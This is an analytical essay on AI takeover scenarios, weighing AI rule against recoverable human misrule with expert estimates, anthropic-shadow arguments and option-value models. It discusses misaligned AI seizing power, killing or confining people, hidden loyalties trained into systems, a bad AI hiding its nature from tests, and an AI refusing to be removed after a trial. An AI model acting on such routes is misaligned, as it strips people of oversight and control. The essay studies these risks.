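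Jedlička's objection makes gradual disempowerment seem less certain, but not easier to reverse once it has happened. People resist by withholding things such as votes, labour or obedience, which matter less as AI takes over more of the work. His argument is therefore a good reason to expect resistance early on, when it would be most effective.

### When AI no longer needs people

Bales argues that an AI with overwhelming power would not necessarily leave people with none. The argument distinguishes power over other people, which is always at someone's expense, from the power to do things, which need not be. For example, a researcher who cures cancer can become rich while also giving patients more years to live as they choose. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal, is about the power to do things.

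An AI has a reason to control people only if it can use their work or they pose a threat to it. Bales suggests that there may be a "Goldilocks zone" in which an AI is strong enough to dominate people but weak enough to have a reason to. An AI that grew beyond this zone might leave people alone, so their disempowerment could be temporary. This is the most hopeful possibility at the third stage because people would not have to defeat the AI.

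However, an AI can ruin people's lives without wanting to control them. An AI with modest goals will need few resources and could easily leave people the rest. But some AIs might have what Bales calls broadly scoped goals, which extend over long periods and vast distances and for which more is always better. Such an AI might take the land and energy that people live on, just as a mining company can destroy a village without wanting to govern it. Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will have such goals.

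He also describes an intermediate case in which people keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Human societies could flourish and vote out bad governments, which would meet Popper's criterion. But people would have no say in nearly everything that happened from then on. This would be a recovery to someone who cares about self-government but an almost total loss to someone who cares mainly about humanity's potential.

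If the AI didn't withdraw voluntarily, people would need some way to force it to. Bales mentions the possibility that people might hold weapons so destructive, and so well protected against a first strike, that taking the Earth would not be worth the risk to the AI. People would need to have these weapons before the AI gained control, since it would be unlikely to let them build any afterwards. Even then, the weapons might only help people keep what they still held, because a threat that deters an attack is not always enough to win back lost territory.

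The remaining hope is that the AI's rule breaks down by itself, for instance because its goals drift or its copies come into conflict. Survivors would then need the skills to run a society without it, as the trained people who survived the war in Germany and Japan had after 1945. If an AI ruled for a century and did all the skilled work, nobody alive at the end would ever have managed a power station, a hospital or a government. Books and recordings would help, if the AI had kept them. But a population of billions that depended on automated farms would have only weeks to learn, and many people would probably die when the machines stopped.

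Survivors would be much better prepared to regain control if they kept their own farms, workshops and local councils under AI rule, but the AI would decide whether they could keep them.

### Whether takeover would mean extinction

People could not regain control if a takeover killed everyone, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it would. They think an AI would have goals that its developers did not choose, and that almost no goal is best served by keeping billions of people alive and free, because people use land, energy and materials that the AI could put to other uses. On this view, the AI would not need to hate people to kill them. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008, in a sentence Bales quotes, that human bodies consist of atoms an AI could use for something else.

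Soares answers several objections in an online essay, *But why would the AI kill us?*. One is that an AI might trade with people, but Soares argues that it could build a machine to do the same work without payment. Another is that the AI might leave people behind and go into space. He replies that they could then build another AI, which might become a rival, and asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agreed in a reply to the essay that a takeover could well involve billions of deaths, but he put the chance nearer to 50 percent than 99.

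In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of the people then alive would die on average, and the chance of extinction within 300 years would be about 25 percent. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

His main reason for expecting survivors is that an AI would give up very little by keeping people alive. An AI with no interest in human survival would kill everyone, probably as a side effect of expanding its industry. But sparing people would probably delay that expansion by less than a month, causing the AI to lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. So even a very slight preference for human survival might be enough. The AI might have picked up such a preference in training, or it might expect to meet aliens who would reward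 it for having spared us.

Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that an AI would have at least this slight motivation, and a 15 to 20 percent chance that the motivation would not be enough to protect people. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay mattered a great deal, it might be racing other AIs and unable to slow down, or it might never act on such a small priority. Together these estimates give people roughly a 70 percent chance of protection from industrial expansion, which he raises a little because some AIs might care about people a lot or might not want to expand quickly. He arrives at a 15 percent chance that expansion kills everyone.

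He then adds about 4 percentage points for an AI that actively wants people dead and about 5 for a takeover that itself kills everyone, for example because the AI is too weak to win safely any other way, which brings the total to roughly 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases he expects about 35 percent of people to die. That adds about 26 points, so the expected death toll is about half of all people.

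A commenter on the notes accepted most of this reasoning but put the chance that an AI would care even slightly about people at no more than 10 to 15 percent. The commenter argued that if developers had managed to make an AI care about people for their own sake, they would probably have succeeded well enough to prevent the takeover. If that is right, and an AI that didn't care at all would kill everyone, the chance of extinction rises from 25 percent to at least 85 percent. Nearly all of the disagreement is therefore about how much of what developers tried to teach an AI would remain in one that took over anyway.

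Greenblatt has the stronger argument about resources, since sparing people would take almost none of a powerful AI's. The commenter's point about motive is harder to answer. Training might make an AI somewhat decent without making it obedient, as Davidson expects. But nobody has observed an AI that took over, and the behaviour of systems that can't take over is weak evidence of what one would do after succeeding.

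In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, examined whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. They could not show that an AI would definitely be able to kill everyone by any of these means, but they could not rule it out. People are numerous, adaptable and widely scattered, so the AI would have to pursue extinction deliberately and keep its own machines running without human maintenance. This makes extinction unlikely in the first two stages, while AI still needs people. Extinction is more plausible in the third stage, when AI could run its own industry, because that industry could kill everyone as a side effect, without a deliberate plan.

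Survivors might also be very poorly placed to regain control. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a slight wish to keep people alive might still boil the oceans and house the survivors in a shelter. It might instead scan their brains and run them as software, which he doesn't count as death if they consent. People in a shelter would be extremely unlikely to regain control, since they could not leave without the AI's help. This outcome would be nearly as permanent as extinction, although much better for the people inside than dying.

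### What surveys of experts measure

The best-known surveys of expert opinion do not separate extinction from permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences, asks for the probability that advances in AI will cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In its 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, the median answer was 5 percent. The group asked a different set of respondents for the probability that this would happen because people could not control AI. Their median was 10 percent, even though this event is narrower and so cannot be more likely. The answers evidently depend a good deal on wording, and most respondents had probably not thought about the question for long.

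The question asks only about permanent outcomes, so the answers are not evidence that a takeover would be permanent. A researcher who expected AI to take over and people to regain power 200 years later would have to exclude that scenario. An answer of 5 percent could come from a researcher who thought takeover unlikely but certain to last, or from one who thought it likely but usually temporary. To test whether AI rule would be permanent when human misrule has not been, a survey would need separate questions about how likely a takeover is, how likely people are to survive it, and how likely the survivors are to regain control within, say, a century or a thousand years.

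Greenblatt's estimates cover only the second of these questions. If he is right, about three quarters of takeovers would leave survivors, and in those cases a defender of the asymmetry would need a reason other than extinction to think the loss would be permanent. The commenter's figure is at most 15 percent, which would mean that the question of how survivors might regain control would rarely arise.

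## Whether human rule could itself become irreversible

After every period of human misrule so far, people have had another chance to govern better, but this does not show that they always will. Historians can study only the disasters that some people survived. Outsiders can record the loss of a single people or its language, as linguists did when the last speaker of Ubykh died, but if a government had caused human extinction, nobody would be left to record it.

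If human rule could also lead to something nobody can undo, the strength of the asymmetry between AI and human rule depends on how large the risk is under each.

### The anthropic shadow

In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom tried to work out how much this gap in the record distorts estimates of risk. Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe, such as a giant volcanic eruption. P is the chance that it happened in a given period of the past, and Q is the chance that humanity survives it. In their example, P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1.

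Suppose an eruption strikes 1,000 of 2,000 Earth-like planets, and people survive on only 100 of those. People then remain on 1,100 planets, of which 100 have had an eruption. Anyone who judged by that share would put the chance of an eruption at 1 in 11 when it is really 1 in 2, an underestimate by a factor of 5.5. In general, if P is the chance of an eruption and Q is the chance that people survive one, the factor is (1 − P + PQ)/Q, which grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people "should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly kill everyone.

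"Anthropic Shadow" uses its title term for the range of past events that no survivor could find evidence of. For example, nobody could discover the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that hit Earth in the last million years, because the impact would have left nobody to look for it. The paper is mainly about natural hazards, and it says that deep history is generally a poor guide to dangers that people create.

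The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risk, because survival is itself evidence that the danger is low, and this evidence cancels the distortion.

Some invented numbers show how the cancelling works. Suppose people are trying to work out which of two worlds they live in. Each period of history has a 1 in 2 chance of a giant eruption in the dangerous world and a 1 in 11 chance in the safer one. In both, humanity has a 1 in 10 chance of surviving any eruption. People look back over eleven periods and find one eruption.

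Humanity's survival and the record of exactly one eruption together favour the safer world by about 70 to 1. Humanity would have had only about a 0.14 percent chance of surviving all eleven periods in the dangerous world, compared with 39 percent in the safer one, so survival alone favours the safer world by about 280 to 1. Among survivors, a record with exactly one eruption is about four times as common in the dangerous world, which lowers the ratio to 70 to 1. Someone who thinks only about the anthropic shadow will consider just this second factor and say that the record fits the dangerous world. The combined ratio is the same as it would be if people had been counting coin tosses and nobody's life had depended on the result.

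Thomas also imagines a Martian who watches Earth from a safe distance. She could have seen humanity die out, so her observations aren't limited to outcomes in which humans survive. A geologist on Earth knows the same facts about past eruptions and human survival, and Thomas sees no reason why being on Earth should lead the geologist to a different estimate.

Thomas expects disagreement about one step. Some theories of probability treat a person's place among everyone who ever lives as evidence about how many people there are. Under these theories, people might have to adjust the probability they assign to an outcome whenever it affects the size of the population. Thomas replies that ordinary reasoning about a coin toss should not depend on how many people the toss will eventually bring into existence. An earlier forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also rejects the adjustment, though its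 author claims to be extremely uncertain.

Thomas's argument seems stronger. The figure of 1 in 11 correctly describes what survivors will find if the true chance is 1 in 2, but people who don't know the true chance also have to consider how likely they were to survive at each possible value. He grants that if an event would certainly kill everyone, its observed rate of zero is probably an underestimate. Similarly, a coin that lands tails 1,000 times in a row probably has some small chance of landing heads.

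The anthropic shadow would not hide a permanent tyranny, because its subjects would know they were living under one. But the lack of one so far proves little about whether one could arise. Finnveden and colleagues made the same point about world governments.

### What 81 years of survival can show

Even if survival counts fully as evidence, it is weak evidence when the period is short. People have had nuclear weapons only since 1945. If civilisation had faced a 1 percent chance of ending in each year since then, it would still have had a 44 percent chance of reaching 2026 (0.99^81).

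If the yearly risk had been 0.1 percent, the chance of reaching 2026 would have been 92 percent. Survival favours the lower figure by only about two to one, so someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should still give 1 percent about a one in three chance of being right. At 1 percent a year, civilisation has about a 37 percent chance of lasting another century, compared with about a 90 percent chance at 0.1 percent. People would have to survive for roughly 330 years in total before the evidence favoured the lower figure by 20 to 1.

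The record is strong evidence against much greater dangers. If the danger were 5 percent a year, the chance of getting this far would have been less than 2 percent. Humanity's long earlier history is also good evidence that asteroids and volcanoes rarely kill everyone, but it provides very little evidence about weapons that earlier people didn't have.

### The submarine B-59

Near misses might add some evidence to such a short record. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union sent four submarines towards Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo that the US Navy did not know about. According to the National Security Archive (2012), which publishes declassified documents, the captains had spoken instructions to use these torpedoes if the Americans attacked and holed their submarines. The navy planned to drop small, harmless explosive charges to signal submarines to surface.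 American diplomats told Moscow about the signal, but the captains later said they never received the message.

On the night of 27 October, one of the submarines, B-59, had to surface because its batteries had run down. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the conning tower with Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff. Arkhipov described the scene in a 1997 talk, which the National Security Archive (2022) published in English. American planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the tower, shone searchlights and fired more than 300 cannon shells. The lights blinded Savitsky, who could not understand what was happening. Arkhipov said that a captain in that position could have instinctively dived and assumed that war had begun. He avoided saying how close Savitsky had come to using the nuclear torpedo, or what he had done himself.

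Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said in a 2012 interview that Savitsky ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but that a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway down. By his account, Arkhipov saw that the Americans were only signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

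Ketov was not on board, and three officers who were there gave a different account. According to Peace News, they said Savitsky ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo while B-59 was still under water, then changed his mind and surfaced. None of the three saw what happened between Savitsky and Arkhipov on the tower. The best-known account comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team, and the National Security Archive calls it controversial. Peace News adds that Savitsky could not have fired without the consent of two other senior officers.

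Most accounts agree that a frightened captain called for the torpedo and that nobody fired it. They disagree about when he gave the order, and nobody can say how much depended on Arkhipov.

A torpedo that sank an American ship would have led to an irreversible catastrophe only if the United States had retaliated, the exchange had grown into a general nuclear war, and the survivors had been unable to rebuild. Suppose, for illustration, that Savitsky had a 1 in 5 chance of firing, that firing had a 1 in 2 chance of starting a general war, and that humanity had a 1 in 100 chance of never recovering from such a war. The incident then carried a 1 in 10 chance of a war that would have been disastrous for the people of 1962, but a 1 in 1,000 chance of an irreversible catastrophe for the species.

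Some near misses also look less dangerous on closer inspection. In September 1983, Soviet satellites wrongly reported an American missile launch, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. Pavel Podvig, on his research site Russian Nuclear Forces (2022), praises Petrov's decision but doubts that it prevented a war, although popular accounts say that Petrov saved the world. At least three command centres stood between Petrov's unit and any decision to act. More importantly, Podvig writes, the Soviet Union planned to retaliate only after nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory. If the alarm had been believed, it could have led at most to a preliminary command, which prepared the forces to launch.

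Anyone who counts near misses as evidence of danger should also count whatever stopped them as evidence of safety, if it would work again. A rule against launching on a warning alone might work every time, unlike a chance event such as a blocked stairway.

### Ord's estimates

The record is too short to settle the matter, so anyone who wants a figure has to judge each danger separately. For *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe, as he defines it, within a hundred years. He discussed the estimates in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*.

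| Danger | Ord's estimate in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Human-made dangers that nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural dangers | 1 in 10,000 |
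| All of them together | 1 in 6 |

These estimates are one person's judgments. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's caveat that they show "the right order of magnitude, rather than a more precise probability". *Critical review of 'The Precipice'* (Fodor, 2020) challenged his treatment of AI and pandemics, which account for most of the total risk he estimates.

Ord has since changed his mind about some of the individual risks. In a 2024 lecture, *The Precipice revisited*, he said he thought the risk from climate change was falling, because countries were making progress on emissions and scientists now thought extreme warming less likely. He thought the risk of nuclear war had risen since Russia invaded Ukraine, and that COVID-19 had exposed weak institutions but also sped up vaccine development. In a later interview with The Generalist, he still put the total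 risk at roughly one in six.

AI accounts for about 60 percent of that total, so a supporter of the comparison who cites one in six as the danger of leaving people in charge is citing mostly the danger of AI. Human misgovernment could still be blamed for that danger, since people would build the AI. But it would be strange to treat the risk that people might carelessly allow an AI takeover as a reason to welcome one.

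Without AI, Ord's figures imply a risk of between 7 and 9 percent a century, depending on whether one starts from his rounded total or the separate entries. This is still a serious objection to the asymmetry. At a steady 8 percent a century, humanity would have only about a 43 percent chance of getting through the next thousand years. Someone who accepts these figures can say that human misrule will probably remain recoverable for some centuries, but not that it always will.

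### A human ruler nobody could remove

Human rule could also become irreversible while leaving people alive. In *The Precipice*, Ord treats Hitler's and Stalin's regimes as a proof of principle, because each kept extreme control over the people of a vast territory. He doubts that either man had the means to make his rule last, but thinks automated monitoring could give later rulers those means.

Fear of catastrophe could help make human rule irreversible. Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, wrote about a world government with no freer countries outside it. According to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, he sees fascism and communism as movements that persuaded people that a grave danger demanded great sacrifices and total control. He worries that fear of climate change or engineered diseases could similarly lead governments to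 unite and watch everyone.

Caplan put the chance of perpetual totalitarianism at 5 percent within 1,000 years. 80,000 Hours thinks the chance is much lower, because most long-lasting totalitarian governments would still end eventually. Ord counts even a regime that ends as an existential catastrophe if, by the time it falls, humanity is more likely to die out or collapse than to recover. If humanity could still achieve everything it could have before, he calls the period a dark age.

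Caplan's 5 percent, spread evenly over ten centuries, comes to about half a percent per century, one twentieth of Ord's figure for AI. The ratio deserves little weight because Caplan and Ord were estimating different things. Caplan was also writing in 2008, before it was reasonable to expect that machines might soon do most of the work of soldiers and officials.

That prospect would free a human ruler from needing other people's cooperation. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) largely agrees with Kulveit and colleagues about how states would act once they no longer needed their people's work, but he worries more about the few people who would control the AI. He treats the worst case as an unlikely extreme, but thinks tyranny by those people "may not be much better than AI Armageddon".

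*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how someone might get into that position. A head of state could staff the army and the ministries with AI systems that obey him even when his orders are illegal. A developer could train a hidden loyalty into systems that other institutions then adopt, and those systems might pass the loyalty on when they help build their successors. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a seizure of power. In each case, the plotters would need far fewer human accomplices than in any past coup, so fewer people could refuse.

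A dictator with loyal machines would have little to fear from mutinous officers or crowds. He could also leave the machines instructions to follow after his death, so his rule could last as long as an AI's. The difference in permanence would then be between rulers who need human soldiers, as every human ruler so far has, and rulers who don't, whether human or AI.

This sort of tyranny is a poor reason to prefer AI rule, though, because both dangers arise from much the same technology: machines that can run an army and a government without human help. People who wanted to avoid both would try to ensure that no person or machine could hold power without the cooperation of many others.

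The two dangers sometimes call for opposite precautions. An AI that obeys its owner perfectly will not seize power for itself, but it will help its owner seize it. An AI that refuses to take part in a coup is safer in the hands of a would-be dictator, but it must be willing to disobey people, and its developers have to trust its judgment about when to do so. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to let outsiders check AI systems for hidden loyalties, and to train the systems to refuse to help with coups. Such training would require an AI to disobey only in a narrow range of cases, which people could test in advance.

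### AI rule as a rescue

If human rule carries a steady risk of irreversible disaster, then disaster is almost certain in the long run. Some people might conclude that an AI ruler that removed the risk could be worth having even if it governed badly. Thirty-five percent of young American voters accepted a limited version of this argument when they told Rasmussen Reports that they would let an AI control the largest militaries to reduce deaths from war. Richard Sutton's remark about the atom bombs came close to the same argument.

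The argument works only if the AI removes the danger, and a misaligned AI would do so only where the danger also threatened its own goals. It would probably prevent nuclear war, since explosions would wreck its power stations and chip factories. It would have no such reason to prevent a pandemic, because machines don't catch diseases. If it no longer needed human workers, it might not spend anything on vaccines.

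The takeover would also be dangerous in itself. Ryan Greenblatt roughly estimated a 25 percent chance that it would lead to human extinction. Even if the AI then protected the survivors perfectly, people would have faced as much risk at once as in about three and a half centuries of human rule, at Ord's 8 percent a century. The equivalent period is longer still, because Ord's 8 percent includes catastrophes that leave survivors.

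Over a much longer period, the same figures imply that humans would be more likely to survive under the AI, provided it kept the survivors safe forever and the risk under human rule stayed at 8 percent a century. Someone who cares only about whether any humans survive could therefore accept the AI's rule. But the survivors would still have lost their say in how the world is run, which is one of the things the rescue was meant to protect.

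The calculation also assumes that people can never make their own rule safer. If they halved the risk each century, from 8 percent to 4, then 2, and so on, they would have about an 85 percent chance of never suffering an irreversible catastrophe. They have sometimes managed to reduce risks. The year after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line so their leaders could communicate quickly. The world's nuclear powers had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and have about 12,000 now. The danger hasn't fallen in proportion, since 12,000 are enough for a terrible war, and Ord thinks the nuclear risk has been rising again. Progress can reverse, and new technology may add dangers faster than people remove the old ones.

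Some precautions could also make human rule less reversible. Monitoring every laboratory in the world might prevent an engineered pandemic, but a government could use the same system to find its opponents. 80,000 Hours says it does not know whether the gain in safety would be worth the risk to freedom, and hopes that people can design forms of surveillance that protect privacy and are accountable to the public. If such a compromise failed, people could change it as long as they were still in charge.

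People could also use AI without giving it power over them, for instance to check orders for dangerous genetic material or to help inspectors verify a treaty, and could take the task away if the system performed badly. Handing over control entirely would have to meet the higher standard of proof required for any permanent ruler. If the AI were misaligned, people would either have lacked evidence that its goals were good or have been misled by the evidence they had.

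## How much the difference in permanence is worth

Three small models help show how much milder an AI's rule could be than human misrule and still do more harm by lasting longer. Their numbers are illustrative unless a source is named. The models treat misrule as a single quantity, although hunger, censorship and having no say in the future are very different.

### Recurring misrule and unbroken misrule

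If a country's misrule has a constant 5 percent chance of ending each year, it lasts 20 years on average (1/0.05). Permanence looks decisive when those 20 years are compared with an AI's rule that could never end.

But human misrule comes back. Suppose a well-governed country has a 2 percent chance each year of falling under misrule again, and each period of misrule lasts 20 years on average. Its periods of good government then last 50 years on average, so it spends 20 of every 70 years, or about 29 percent of its time, under misrule. (If misrule begins at a rate μ and ends at a rate λ, the share is μ/(μ + λ).) Under an AI that misruled without a break, the share would be 100 percent. The fair comparison is between these two shares, and the AI's is 3.5 times as large.

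The same figures let us compare unequal harms. Suppose a year of human misrule does 1 unit of harm and a year of good government does none. Human rule then does about 0.29 units of harm a year in the long run. A permanent AI ruler that did 0.4 units a year would be worse, even though it would be much milder than human misrule at its worst, while one that did 0.2 units would be better. If a year of good government instead does as much good as a year of misrule does harm, human rule averages about +0.43 units a year, and a permanent AI ruler would have to do people that much good to match it.

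The result depends heavily on which human record is used. If autocracy and democracy each last about 28 years, as data on past regimes roughly suggest, the share of time under misrule rises to one half. In a country where autocracy lasts 280 years on average and democracy 28, the share is 91 percent, and a permanent AI ruler nine tenths as harsh as the local dictators would do about as much harm over time as they do. Someone who defends the comparison with such a country in mind has a reasonable case. The model also leaves out the possibility that people get better at preventing misrule or lose the ability to end it.

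The value of preventing a takeover also depends on how long people would otherwise have stayed in control. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney uses "persistence" for how long the state one is trying to bring about would last, and "complement persistence" for how long the state one is trying to avoid would last. An improvement is worth most when both states last. He adds the rates of switching in each direction, because a switch either way ends the difference that the improvement made. In the example above, the combined rate is 7 percent a year, so saving a country from misrule today gains it 1/0.07, or about 14, good years on average. That is less than the 20 years that misrule lasts, because the country might fall under misrule later anyway.

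If an AI's rule cannot end, the value of preventing it depends on how long people would otherwise have gone without some other irreversible catastrophe. Ord's figures put the chance of one from causes other than AI at about 8 percent a century. At that rate, preventing a permanent takeover would gain about 1,200 years of human control on average, assuming that the other catastrophe would be just as bad. It would gain far more if people reduced that risk.

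### Keeping the choice open

Economists explained in the 1970s why an irreversible step can be a mistake even if its expected value is positive (Arrow and Fisher 1974, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*; Henry 1974, *Investment decisions under uncertainty*). *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) restates the idea with a piece of land that someone can preserve or develop in each of two periods. Development is irreversible. The decision-maker is uncertain about the future benefits now but will know them at the start of the second period, so developing the land at once gives up the chance to use that knowledge.

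The same reasoning applies to handing power to an AI. Suppose continued human rule is worth 0 per period, while AI rule is worth +1 per period with probability 0.8 and −3 with probability 0.2, for an average of 0.2. Suppose also that people find out after one period which kind of AI they have.

| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over now, irreversibly | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
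| Wait, learn, then decide | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Try the AI, learn, then decide | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Wait but learn nothing | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the second period, people hand over power only if the AI is good, which has an 80 percent chance and is worth 1. Otherwise they keep human rule, which is worth 0, so the expected value is 0.8. An immediate handover also has a positive expected value, but it is only half as good as waiting. Fisher notes that the advantage of waiting does not depend on risk aversion.

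The option value is the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it, here 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. It cannot be negative, because people who learn something can still make the choice they would have made anyway.

In the model, good and bad AI rule last the same length of time, so permanence magnifies both equally. Waiting is still better, because people who wait can accept the good AI and turn down the bad one. This is a problem for the view that permanence favours neither side.

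The longer a handover binds people, the more they gain by waiting. If the AI's rule lasted 100 periods instead of two, an immediate handover would be worth 20 and waiting one period would be worth about 79. By waiting, people would still give up only one period of AI rule, and in each of the other 99 they would benefit from what they had learned.

### What people can learn, and how

The case for waiting depends on learning, which the OECD lists, along with uncertainty and irreversibility, as one of the conditions for this kind of option value. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which information arrives with time whatever people decide. If people learned nothing by waiting, waiting would be worth 0.2 and an immediate handover 0.4, so they should hand over at once.

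That conclusion depends on a generous assumption about how likely the AI is to be good. If that chance were below 75 percent, the AI's rule would have a negative expected value, and people who could learn nothing more should never hand over power.

A bad AI might also hide what it is. Suppose a good AI always passes a test and a bad one passes with probability *m*. Waiting is then worth 0.8 − 0.6*m* over two periods, which is better than an immediate handover only if *m* is below two thirds. But if the AI would rule for 100 periods, waiting is better even if the test catches only one bad AI in a hundred. So even a very weak test could be worth waiting for when the AI's rule would be permanent.

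Some economists doubt that people can learn much about AI without using it. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, finds that if regulators learn about harms only from real-world adoption, faster adoption is generally favoured because it lets them discover the harms and respond sooner. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples. People can still respond to those harms after discovering them, but they could not respond to a takeover if they learned about it only by undergoing one.

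Society can adopt a transformative technology gradually instead of waiting or adopting it fully. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, conclude that it should do so if it can learn about the risks over time. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both by waiting and by scaling the technology up. Waiting delays the benefits, while scaling up may be impossible to reverse. They show that the best worst-case guarantee comes from a cap on how far a company can scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as news arrives. A company that has scaled up slowly can still stop at a low level if the news is bad.

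A trial comes out best in the table, but only because people can end it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper about firms adopting AI, repeats a warning from earlier work on investment that a staged decision preserves an option only if there is a credible right to stop and a limit to the possible loss. Suppose a bad AI on trial has a probability *u* of making itself impossible to remove. Over two periods, the trial beats waiting only if *u* is below one third. If an AI that refused to leave would rule for 100 periods, *u* has to be below about 1 in 300. A trial of an AI in government would therefore require very strong evidence that people could end the trial.

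### Danger while people wait

Human rule can also end in disaster while people are waiting. Let *q* be the chance that this happens in the first period, and suppose the disaster has a value of −3 and rules out any later handover. Waiting is now worth 0.8(1 − *q*) − 3*q*, or 0.8 − 3.8*q*. That is more than the 0.4 from an immediate handover only if *q* is below about 10.5 percent. Waiting is worth 0.61 if *q* is 5 percent but only 0.04 if *q* is 20 percent, in which case handing over to the AI immediately would be better.

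If the AI's rule and the disaster both lasted 100 periods and did the same amount of harm in each, the limit would rise to almost 16 percent. Ord's figures imply a danger of about 8 percent if people waited one century and 22 percent if they waited three. On those figures, waiting a century would be justified if it settled what kind of AI they were dealing with, but three centuries would be too long.

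What AI developers do in the meantime also adds to the danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes the risk of training stronger models from the risk of operating existing ones. A pause in development stops the first risk while it lasts, but the second continues. The extra time is valuable only if safety research produces better protection, and nobody has measured how productive that research is.

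In Gan's model, a laboratory first devotes all its computing power to safety research, then follows its original development path with a delay of at most a year. In one scenario, this reduces the chance of an irreversible loss of control from 75 percent at full speed to 8 percent. The scenario is based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than on measurements. If safety research were less productive, staying within the same risk limit could take years longer.

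*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) summarises a simple model by Binder, in which the best time to stop waiting and go ahead is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background risk of other disasters. Suppose an AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well, and another year of research would raise that to 81 percent. The extra year is worthwhile if the chance of some other disaster in that year is below about 1.2 percent, provided that such a disaster would be as bad as the AI turning out badly and the delay does little other harm.

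In Bostrom's models, both very fast and very slow safety progress favour launching early. If progress is fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, people gain little by waiting. But if the initial risk is extremely high and safety barely improves, the best choice is never to launch.

### Which years count

How much permanence matters also depends on how far ahead one looks. The table shows the expected years of misrule for a country under misrule today, at the rates used earlier.

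| Years considered | Human misrule that ends and never returns | Human misrule that recurs | Permanent misrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18 | 24 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 296 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 286,000 | 1,000,000 |

Over 50 years, permanent misrule lasts less than three times as long as a single spell of human misrule, and over a million years it lasts 50,000 times as long. But if human misrule recurs, the ratio stays close to 3.5 however far ahead one looks, though the absolute difference keeps growing, to more than 700,000 years in the last row. The claim that permanence makes AI misrule incomparably worse relies either on that absolute difference or on the unrealistic assumption that human misrule never recurs.

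People who live under good government today would lose more from a permanent tyranny. At the same rates, they could expect about 10 years of misrule in the next 50 if humans stayed in charge, compared with all 50 if the tyranny began now.

Discounting the future has much the same effect as looking only a few decades ahead. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, permanent misrule counts as about 33 undiscounted years and a spell of human misrule as 12.5, so permanent misrule counts 2.7 times as much. At 0.1 percent a year, it counts about 51 times as much.

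There are two reasons to give the future less weight. One is that later events may undo whatever people achieve now, and Tarsney notes that this possibility acts like a discount rate. The other is pure time preference, the economists' term for caring less about what happens just because it happens later. At 3 percent a year, pure time preference would make one year of misrule now matter as much as 2.6 million such years five centuries from now. Parfit argued that distance in time matters no more in itself than distance in space, and most people would find it strange to care less about a tyranny's victims because they lived further away. Pure time preference therefore seems a poor reason to dismiss permanence, although uncertainty about later events may be a good one.

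### Whose lives count

People who care only about those now alive can accept large risks from AI. Bostrom assumes that people have about 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence could extend this to about 1,400 by ending ageing. If failure would kill everyone at once, launching a superintelligence increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, where *x* is the chance of failure. That holds for any risk below 97 percent. He compares the choice to dangerous surgery for a fatal illness.

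If yearly death rates are constant and match those life expectancies, a 3 percent discount rate would reduce the acceptable risk to about 44 percent, because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* gives a more cautious figure but raises a similar worry. In its model, risks of a few percent can easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even higher risks.

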